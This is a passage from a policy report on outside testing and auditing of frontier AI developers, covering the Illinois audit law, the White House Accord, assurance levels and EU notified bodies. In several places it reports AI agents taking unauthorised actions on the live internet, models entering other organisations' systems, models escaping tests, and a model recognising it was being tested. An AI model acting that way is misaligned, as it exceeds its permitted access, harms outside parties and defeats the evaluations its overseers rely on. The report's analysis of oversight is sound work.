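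Both organisations were open about this, whereas a less scrupulous evaluator might have reported a pass. Even so, a reader who knew only that Apollo had tested the model before release would have drawn the wrong conclusion. What evaluators can prove about a model that recognises tests is a separate problem, but in this case a lack of time determined the outcome.

Tests of safeguards more often lead to changes, because the developer can fix a specific flaw and retry the attack. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes rounds of internal and external attacks followed by repairs, and the company reuses old attacks to check that they still fail. Reports on a model's general behaviour give the developer less to repair. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

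### Should governments or private groups do the testing?

Part of the case for government testers is that officials with security clearances can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking to write harder tests, and can keep the answers from leaking. Private evaluators without clearances can't use the federal benchmark. VandeHei also argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with both the skill and the staff to red-team the leading models.

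The NSA's code-breaking expertise makes it well placed to judge whether a model can break into a network, but gives it no obvious advantage in judging whether a model deceives its users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the relevant skills can catch a mistake.

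Government testers may face political pressure too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Outsiders can't tell who is right as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

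Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, so that society does not depend entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo, which would presumably gain from such a system. A developer may withhold its next model from an evaluator that annoys it, and Brundage and colleagues do acknowledge that auditors' independence needs protection from the companies they examine.

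The Federation of American Scientists proposes a middle course, in which federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute would run the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window. The senators negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models also disagree about who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

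Any of these testers could itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026 the British institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute has since tightened its security and says work remains. It is one of the largest and best-funded teams in the field, so before developers give a smaller evaluator a model without safeguards, they have good reason to ask how the evaluator would contain it.

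## What must an outside audit of a frontier AI developer cover?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether a company follows the state's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, which mostly means checking whether it does what it said it would. Six companies have also promised President Trump that they will bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and they have until 31 December 2026 to hire them. Neither arrangement requires anyone to certify that a model is safe.

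### How the audit clause became law

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. It also would have directed a state agency to write binding rules for the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no audit clause.

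New York's RAISE Act also originally required an annual audit, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

Illinois gives auditors a narrower job than California's SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its audit covered the section containing that prohibition. An auditor would therefore have had to ask whether a developer's judgement of the risk was reasonable. The section that Illinois auditors will check contains no such prohibition, so they can complete an audit without answering that question. Illinois also leaves out the binding rules for auditors that California had planned.

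### What the Illinois auditor checks

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's bill calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks, as well as the rule against false statements.

The law requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whatever the company promises in it. If the company promises that two outside teams will test each model for a week, the auditor can check the number of teams and how long they tested. If it promises only "appropriate testing", almost any testing will satisfy the promise. The audit therefore adds to companies' existing incentive to keep their promises vague.

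The rule against false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk as well as what it says about its own compliance, so an auditor has to compare what the company told the public with what its staff knew. An auditor could challenge a company under this rule even if the company had followed its framework perfectly.

The auditor must write a report that covers:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
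- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough power
- who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

The lead auditor signs the report. The part on internal controls may be the most useful, because the auditor must assess those controls in detail even after finding no deviation, and because most published frameworks barely covered them in 2025.

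Incident reporting is largely outside the audit. Section 15 of the Illinois legislation requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the auditor need not check whether the company met these deadlines. The auditor will check whether the company's framework describes how it responds to incidents and whether the company follows the framework.

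This looks like an oversight, because audits of incident reporting matter elsewhere in the bill. Section 17 lets a developer satisfy the Illinois law by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has approved. One condition is that the federal rule must require outside audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting.

### Who can do the audit and what they can see

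Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but does not require accreditation. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such experts.

The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the standards for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document it, but not how hard a test of biological knowledge should be. No comparable standards exist yet for frontier AI.

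Few organisations have both the technical and the assurance skills that an audit needs. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, observes in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia, so that a group such as METR might test the model while an accounting firm examined the records.

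Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have a financial interest, but the bill does not define the term, so it is harder to say whether a large consulting contract or a joint investment would count.

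The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible when a document explains how to get past a safeguard, but they make it hard for the auditor to prove later what a document contained. The clause does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor would have to argue that these count as necessary materials, and a reluctant developer could argue that reading the test records is enough.

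### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The bill is unclear about whether officials can read the full report. Section 10(d) gives them access on request, but only "with redactions". Yet Section 15 exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the state will sometimes have them. The attorney general might obtain one through an investigation, but ordinarily the auditor sees more than the officials who enforce the law.

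A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 April to hire an auditor. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

A critical audit report doesn't itself trigger a penalty. The state would have to act on the underlying violation, for which a large developer can owe up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each later time. Skipping the audit is also a violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's sales. But a developer that receives a critical report must publish it and send it to the attorney general within a month, which gives the state evidence against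 the developer. Auditors and developers will probably argue mostly about which deviations are "material".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom's veto, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The document has one page of text and one of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

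The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
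3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording of the third layer, which includes the phrase "as intended." That presumably means as the company intended, so this auditor, like the one in Illinois, measures the company against its own plans.

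The Accord goes further than the Illinois law in two respects. It has the auditor report to an independent board committee, as financial auditors do, whereas the Illinois law does not specify whom in the company the auditor reports to. It also covers smaller incidents, such as a model escaping from a test and breaking into one company's network. The Accord's first layer is meant to prevent this, but the damage would rarely be enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the Illinois law. Mascellino connects the first layer's wording with recent disclosures by Anthropic, which had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and by Meta and OpenAI, which had reported incidents of their own.

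The Accord gives much less detail about the audit itself. Desai points out that it does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm her point by reading the third layer, which is one sentence long. The layers also do not require the company to publish anything, and they specify no consequences for a breach.

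According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, though the document says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor might face penalties under ordinary consumer-protection law, but not under the Accord.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to have met to review compliance.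 Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The December statement also changes the outsider's job. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work, and now it is to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing the models continuously. A company could choose whichever reading suited it, and the September phrase "auditor or evaluator" already allowed both.

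| | Illinois, Section 10(d) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law | Voluntary |
| Who must have an audit | Every large frontier developer | Six signatories |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with Section 10, including the company's own framework | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended |
| Auditor's competence | Demonstrated, with access to frontier safety experts | Not defined |
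| Independence | No financial interest; pay not tied to results | "Independent", not defined |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Not defined |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | None required |
| First deadline | Hire an auditor from 1 January 2028 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Breach | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No stated consequence |

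The Accord cannot replace the Illinois audit through Section 17. It is not a law or regulation, and even if the state accepted it as a guidance document, it lacks the required audits of incident reporting.

### Auditors named so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named outside assessors and connected them with the Accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

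Accenture's work includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). "Embedded" evaluators work inside the company, where they can observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Checking those commitments is an audit in the Illinois sense, while the other tasks are tests. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

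*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself pays Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. If Anthropic wants Accenture as its statutory auditor in 2028, Illinois will have to decide whether this gives either company a "financial interest" in the other.

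OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes.

OpenAI says this fulfils the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that plausible and thinks the four groups are well chosen, but says the programme falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give outsiders the same access as employees. AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Accord is easy to fulfil because it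 sets no minimum level of access, so both sides can be right.

METR is on both lists, and such a small group would soon run short of people if the other four signatories wanted it too.

### How much an auditor can conclude

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion even if one only read what the company sent and the other spent months with its staff and servers. The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define would let readers tell such audits apart.

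| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties claimed | Yes; the best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
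| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet |
| 4 | As little as possible on trust | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

The non-public information can include a model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power among projects, minutes of its safety decisions, and interviews with staff. How much of this an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and level. Safety auditors ask about computing power because it is hard to hide a large model from someone who can see what every chip is doing.

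Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They argue that the leading companies should move to level 2 because risk comes from the combination of software, hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm without being released. An auditor who tests only the product can't see most of these risks.

Their audits would also cover more than Illinois requires, addressing four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Illinois covers the first two only when the harm could be catastrophic and the third mainly for unreleased model weights, and it does not cover the fourth.

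An annual report also goes out of date quickly. If an auditor signs off in March and the company releases a new model in May, the March report may remain the latest on its website for another ten months. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. Illinois requires no further audit between annual audits, although the developer must still publish a transparency report for the new model.

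### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Calder is an invented developer with $2 billion in revenue. Under its framework, a model is dangerous in biology if it correctly answers at least 80% of the 200 questions on an in-house test. Staff give the test to the version that customers will use, and a senior executive must approve each release. Calder also promises a yearly check of models that it uses only internally. It keeps all of these promises.

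Calder's newest model refuses 80 of the questions and answers 90 of the others correctly, so it scores 45% and the executive approves it. But Calder's researchers also have a version that doesn't refuse, and it answers 150 correctly, or 75%. Experienced biologists average 110, or 55%.

The framework therefore treats a refusal to answer as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, and it sets the danger threshold so high that a model can far outperform the experts without reaching it. The executive who approves releases also runs sales. Calder's engineers have been using a stronger model for eight months, but nobody has tested it for dangerous abilities because the next annual check isn't due yet.

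In the Illinois audit, the auditor would report that Calder has substantially complied, with no material deviations. In assessing internal controls, the auditor should mention that the executive has two jobs, one of which rewards quick releases. Section 10(d) does not require the auditor to comment on the 80% threshold.

The auditor might do more if Calder's transparency report claimed that the model "lacks expert-level knowledge of biology". Anyone who had seen the 75% result would have to treat that claim as possibly misleading. If the report gave only the 45% score and the threshold, a bold auditor might still call it misleading by omission, but a cautious one would accept it. Calder could also argue that an auditor checking compliance doesn't need to see results from a version Calder never released.

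**The Accord.** An auditor who examined Calder's controls would tell the board committee that they operate as Calder intended. If Calder instead hired an evaluator to attack the model, the evaluator might well get past its refusals and find out how much information it can provide. Either engagement would fulfil the third layer, and the public might not hear about either.

At **Level 1**, an auditor with access to the version that doesn't refuse could reproduce the 75% score and report that the model outperforms experts. The auditor would have to take Calder's word that this version is otherwise the same as the released one, and probably wouldn't learn about the stronger model.

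At Level 2, the auditor would probably discover the stronger model through interviews and computing records, and would learn from the minutes who approves releases. The auditor would also compare the threshold with those of other companies and, if theirs are lower, say that it is too high. If every company had set its threshold at 80%, the auditor would find nothing wrong by comparing it with best practice.

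Audits at Levels 3 and 4 would find the same faults with Calder, because Calder isn't hiding anything. But they would give greater confidence that there is no second, secret model and that nobody has altered the test records.

Calder's case also shows that the level of assurance is separate from the standard an auditor applies. An auditor who addressed only the Illinois question at level 4 would establish, with near certainty, that Calder had followed a bad framework. The public would learn more from a level 1 audit of whether the model knows more than a biologist, even though the auditor would take more on trust.

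Illinois had a reason to choose the narrower question, since there is no agreed threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, and one written into a statute in 2026 might be obsolete before the first audit. Auditing companies against their own commitments at least gives them a reason to keep those commitments. This works better if someone else judges whether the commitments are good enough. The EU's AI Office can do this for companies that sign its code of practice, since it receives their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. No Illinois official has that job. The state's emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the law in an annual report, but the first is due by 1 January 2029, when it may have only a few audits to learn from.

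## Who approves the assessors, and what keeps them independent?

In the EU, a national notifying authority approves each assessor, known as a notified body, and the European Commission and other member states can object before it starts work. The US has no similar system for AI. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a competent auditor, but no one is responsible for deciding in advance which auditors are competent. In both places, the developer normally chooses and pays its assessor, so official approval alone doesn't guarantee independence.

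### From application to approval

A laboratory that tests security cameras and wants to certify face-recognition systems like the stadium company's would apply to a notifying authority in the member state where it is based. The European Commission's *Article 28* requires every state to have at least one such authority, which may not sell assessments or compete for consultancy work. The officials who examine the laboratory may not decide on its application. In Germany, authorities that already approve assessors under product laws also approve them for AI, so the Bundesnetzagentur handles AI in radio equipment.

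According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 29*, the laboratory must describe its assessment activities, the procedures it will follow and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. The laboratory specifies those types with codes introduced by the AI Omnibus. Three codes cover biometric systems and eleven cover AI in regulated products. Another eight describe the underlying technology, so a laboratory that understands one kind of AI cannot automatically assess the others. To assess the stadium system, it would need the codes for remote biometric identification and for machine learning on images and video. If the stadium company later rebuilt its system on a foundation model, the laboratory would need a further code for that.

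Accreditation is the most convenient way for a laboratory to prove its competence, but the Act does not require it. If a laboratory has no certificate from its national accreditation body to attach to its application, it must supply all the documents that the authority needs to verify its compliance and monitor it regularly. A member state can also have its accreditation body examine and monitor laboratories.

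If the laboratory passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure* shows that the notice must include full details of the laboratory's activities, the types of AI it will assess and evidence of its competence. The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object if the laboratory is accredited, and two months if it is not. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the state and the laboratory and decides whether the approval is justified. If nobody objects, the laboratory can start work.

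Other countries have good reason to look closely. One certificate lets the stadium company sell its system throughout the EU, so a lenient authority in one state affects people in all the others. But two weeks gives the other states little time to do more than read the accreditation certificate, so they depend heavily on the accreditation body having checked the assessor properly.

### What the laboratory must prove

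The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out the main tests. The laboratory must be independent of the developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. The laboratory, its senior managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do. They must also avoid any other activity that might compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. The laboratory therefore can't charge the stadium company for advice on how to pass and then examine it. It may still use a certified system that it needs for its own operations, such as face recognition at its entrance.

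These rules deal with ownership and side work better than with ordinary fees. Article 31 sets no limit on how much of a laboratory's income may come from one client. It also omits a rule in Decision 768/2008, the EU's general template for product laws, that forbids tying managers' and assessors' pay to the number or results of assessments. A laboratory that earned half its income from the stadium company would still have to show that its procedures protect its impartiality, but the authority would have no fixed limit for refusing approval.

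Article 31, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires assessors to have permanent access to enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, their data and the Act's requirements. Assessors may subcontract tests if the developer agrees, but they remain fully responsible for the results and need enough expertise of their own to judge them.

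An authority will struggle to check an assessor's expertise in some kinds of AI. One of the technology codes covers emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI", meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. But Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that neither the original Act nor the draft standards define an agent, and that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. An authority that receives an application for this code must largely decide for itself what an expert on agents should know.

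The laboratory also needs appropriate liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability or carries out the assessments itself. The Act sets no minimum sum. Insurance provides some money for victims if a negligent certificate leads to harm, and it gives the insurer a reason to ask how carefully the laboratory works.

A notified body must be a legal entity in a member state, although the European Commission's *Article 39* makes an exception for bodies from countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU. An American evaluator such as METR could not apply from California unless this exception covered it.

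### How a body loses its approval

After approval, the laboratory must update its documents whenever something relevant changes, for example if its only computer vision expert leaves. An authority that has reason to doubt the laboratory must investigate and hear its side. If the doubts prove justified, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval.

The laboratory has 10 days to tell its clients, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*. Within three months, the authority must report to the Commission and the other states on how its decision affects the certificates the laboratory has issued. The authority must also make the laboratory suspend or withdraw any certificates that should not have been granted.

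If the stadium company's certificate was sound but the laboratory has lost its approval altogether, the certificate stays valid for nine months under two conditions. The national authority where the company is registered must confirm that the system poses no risk, and another notified body must take responsibility for the system in writing and finish its own assessment within a year. The authority can extend the nine months in three-month steps, by up to a year in total.

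This protects developers from the consequences of an assessor's failure, but it works only if another competent body has time to take over. If only two or three bodies assess face recognition, withdrawing approval from one could leave its clients unable to find another, so an authority may hesitate to act against a poor assessor.

A national authority might also protect a local laboratory. The European Commission's *Article 37* therefore allows the Commission to investigate a body itself and ask the state to take corrective measures. If the state does nothing, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the approval. Notified bodies must also take part in a coordination group where they can compare methods, which could help expose a body whose standards are much lower than the others'.

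### Bodies already approved under product laws

Many of the assessors that will examine AI in products are already approved under another law, for example to certify medical devices or lifts. To avoid repetition, the AI Omnibus allows an assessor to submit a single application and go through one examination for both the product law and the AI Act. An assessor approved under several product laws applies for AI Act approval only once. The application goes to the authority that handles the product law, which can reuse the documents it already has.

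The single application is available only where the product law itself provides for such a procedure, so the AI Omnibus cannot create it on its own. In other sectors, a body still applies separately, though it can use its existing certificates to speed up the process.

The AI Omnibus also temporarily allows these bodies to assess AI before they are approved under the AI Act. This applies only if an authority has already checked, as part of the body's approval under product law, that it meets the AI Act's rules on independence, outside activities, professional competence and expert staff. A lift inspection body, for example, would need someone who understands machine learning.

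| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force and the temporary power starts |
| 27 January 2028 | The 18 months mentioned in the recital have passed |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for these bodies to apply under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in products begin to apply |

The European Parliament and Council say in recital 18 that the bodies should have this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power expires six months before any manufacturer has to rely on it, so it covers only companies that want an early assessment.

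The article itself sets 28 January 2028 as the deadline to apply but does not state that the power then ends. EU courts do not let a recital override an article, so a body that applied in time has a reasonable argument that it can continue while it waits for an answer. However, the annex of codes allows only bodies designated under the AI Act to carry out conformity assessments. A manufacturer that relied on the more generous reading would risk holding an invalid certificate.

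On the strict reading, a body that applied on the last day would need approval within 187 days to be ready for 2 August. The objection period takes 14 of those days if the body is accredited and about 61 if it is not, leaving the authority roughly 173 or 126 days for its own examination. Approval that late would leave the body no time to assess its clients' products before the rules began, so bodies that want that time need to apply well before the deadline.

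The European Commission listed delays in designating assessors among its reasons for proposing the AI Omnibus. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that approve bodies for AI in medical devices. Notified bodies have a commercial interest in faster approval, since they cannot sell this work without it, but the Commission's account supports their complaint.

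### Counting the notified bodies

*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the bodies notified under the Act, with each body's identification number and approved activities. The list belongs in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies for all EU product laws. Secondary accounts disagree on how many bodies are now approved under the Act, and the number can be confirmed only in NANDO.

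The number of bodies approved under the AI Act is easy to miscount. A body keeps the same identification number under every law, so its presence in NANDO does not show that it may assess AI. Bodies with the temporary power do not yet have AI Act approval, and applicants have neither the power nor the approval. Even a correct total is a poor measure of capacity, because a body approved only for toys cannot help the stadium company. A developer should instead search by code and ask each body how long its queue is.

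### The standards that assessors follow

Accreditation bodies judge assessors against international standards, most of them much older than the AI Act. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry for a European report on AI conformity assessment, lists several of these standards as related documents. Article 32 of the Act could give them a legal role, because an assessor that meets a harmonised standard for assessors is presumed to meet the matching parts of Article 31.

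| Standard | Applies to | What it requires of the assessor | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | People who did not evaluate the product must decide on the certificate | A product, process or service |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Regular follow-up audits over a three-year cycle, and no certifying of clients it has recently advised | A company's way of working |
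| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Additional rules on auditors' AI skills and the time an audit needs | A company's way of managing AI |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Valid methods, an estimate of uncertainty, and comparison with other laboratories | A measurement |

The laboratory in the stadium example might need more than one of these. ISO/IEC 17025 suits running footage through the system and counting false matches. ISO/IEC 17065 suits deciding whether the results justify a certificate, and the laboratory must assign that decision to someone who did not run the tests.

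The laboratory standard is the hardest to apply to advanced AI. Two laboratories that weigh the same piece of metal can check their results against a known value. When two evaluators measure how well a model helps with a cyberattack, no known value exists, and their results may differ because one wrote better prompts. They could still compare results on the same version of the same model, which would at least show how much the results depend on the tester.

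Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and in Europe they review one another. Oversight therefore ends with public authorities checking each other's work. This is sensible if at least some of them have real expertise in AI, but they would miss any gap in knowledge that they all shared.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a model is safe

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems. A company that follows it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, runs internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. Independent bodies certify companies against the standard, and companies like to show customers the certificate.

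The standard does not set a maximum error rate for any model or define which abilities are too dangerous to release. The certifier checks whether the company has a suitable process for setting these limits and follows it. Calder, the invented developer with the 80% threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, could probably get a certificate because it has a process and follows it. The standard contains no figure that the certifier could use to challenge the 80%.

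A certificate also has a scope, which the company proposes. It may cover a customer-service chatbot and leave out a research division that runs a stronger model. The certifier examines samples of records, often without testing a model.

The certificate still has some value. A company with no process for handling complaints is more likely to miss a fault, and a customer choosing between two unknown suppliers learns something from the certificate. But it does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. For quality management, that presumption comes from EN 18286.

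### Competence without accreditation in the US

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but does not specify to whom. The law creates no examination, no list of approved firms and no office that can disqualify a bad auditor. The developer is the first to judge an auditor's competence, when it hires one. The attorney general might later argue that the auditor was unqualified and the audit therefore invalid, but by then the year the audit covered would be over.

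Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee financial auditors. It registers and inspects the firms that audit listed US companies and can bar them from that work. The US also has private accreditation bodies, some of which accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. No accreditation programme covers an auditor's ability to judge a frontier developer's safety practices, which is the main concern in Illinois.

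The open approach leaves room for small groups such as METR and Apollo Research, where the people who know most about testing frontier models work. A formal scheme designed around certification firms could exclude these groups for lack of paperwork. Accreditation in a field without agreed methods may also reward skill at documenting procedures. But if nobody checks qualifications, a developer can choose an auditor that has well-credentialed staff but little intention of looking for problems. Illinois's other rules, which prohibit financial interests and pay tied to the findings, would not prevent this.

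### Accreditation, licences and a profession

Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions to fill the gap. The first is an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, which the evaluation community would set up itself. It would have several tiers and specialist endorsements, so a group could qualify to test cyber capabilities without also proving that it can examine a board's minutes.

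The second is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Its private status is meant to let it keep pace with the industry. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Anyone leaving a developer for an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait before starting the new job.

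The proposed accreditation programme and oversight board depend on each other. An accreditation programme run by evaluators could end up never expelling a member, so it needs a body above it with the power to punish. The board, in turn, needs accredited firms to oversee. Setting up both takes time, and six companies have promised to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026.

Another approach is to license private organisations to write safety standards and check that developers meet them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate such organisations. Developers who voluntarily obtained certification would have received some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a version of the idea and calls the bodies "independent verification organisations".

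Legal protection gives developers a reason to seek certification even if no law requires it, and competing certifiers might find better methods than a single regulator would. But if two certifiers offer the same protection and one has easier tests, developers will prefer the easier one unless the state examines results and revokes licences. To do that, officials would need much of the expertise that they were supposed to get from the certifiers.

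In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government plans to start with individual assessors. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, then a framework of the skills assessors need. These could later support professional certification or registration. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Assessors keep a professional qualification when they change employers, so one who signs a dishonest report could lose more than one contract. The qualification also lets small groups prove their competence without the overheads of a certification firm. However, a voluntary code cannot make a developer open its records, and even a well-trained assessor will miss things if they see only what the developer chooses to show.

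Some firms asking for stricter rules would earn money from them. Desai, who criticized the White House Accord's vague audit terms, runs Schellman, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people from UL Solutions, which tests products, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems, although their contributions do not mean that either company endorses the proposals.

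Commercial interest is a reason to check whom each proposed rule would burden, though it does not make the proposals wrong. Requiring expensive qualifications would mainly burden small competitors. Waiting periods, fee disclosure and inspections by an outside board would also burden the established firms, so those firms' support for these rules is better evidence of good faith.

### Grading independence

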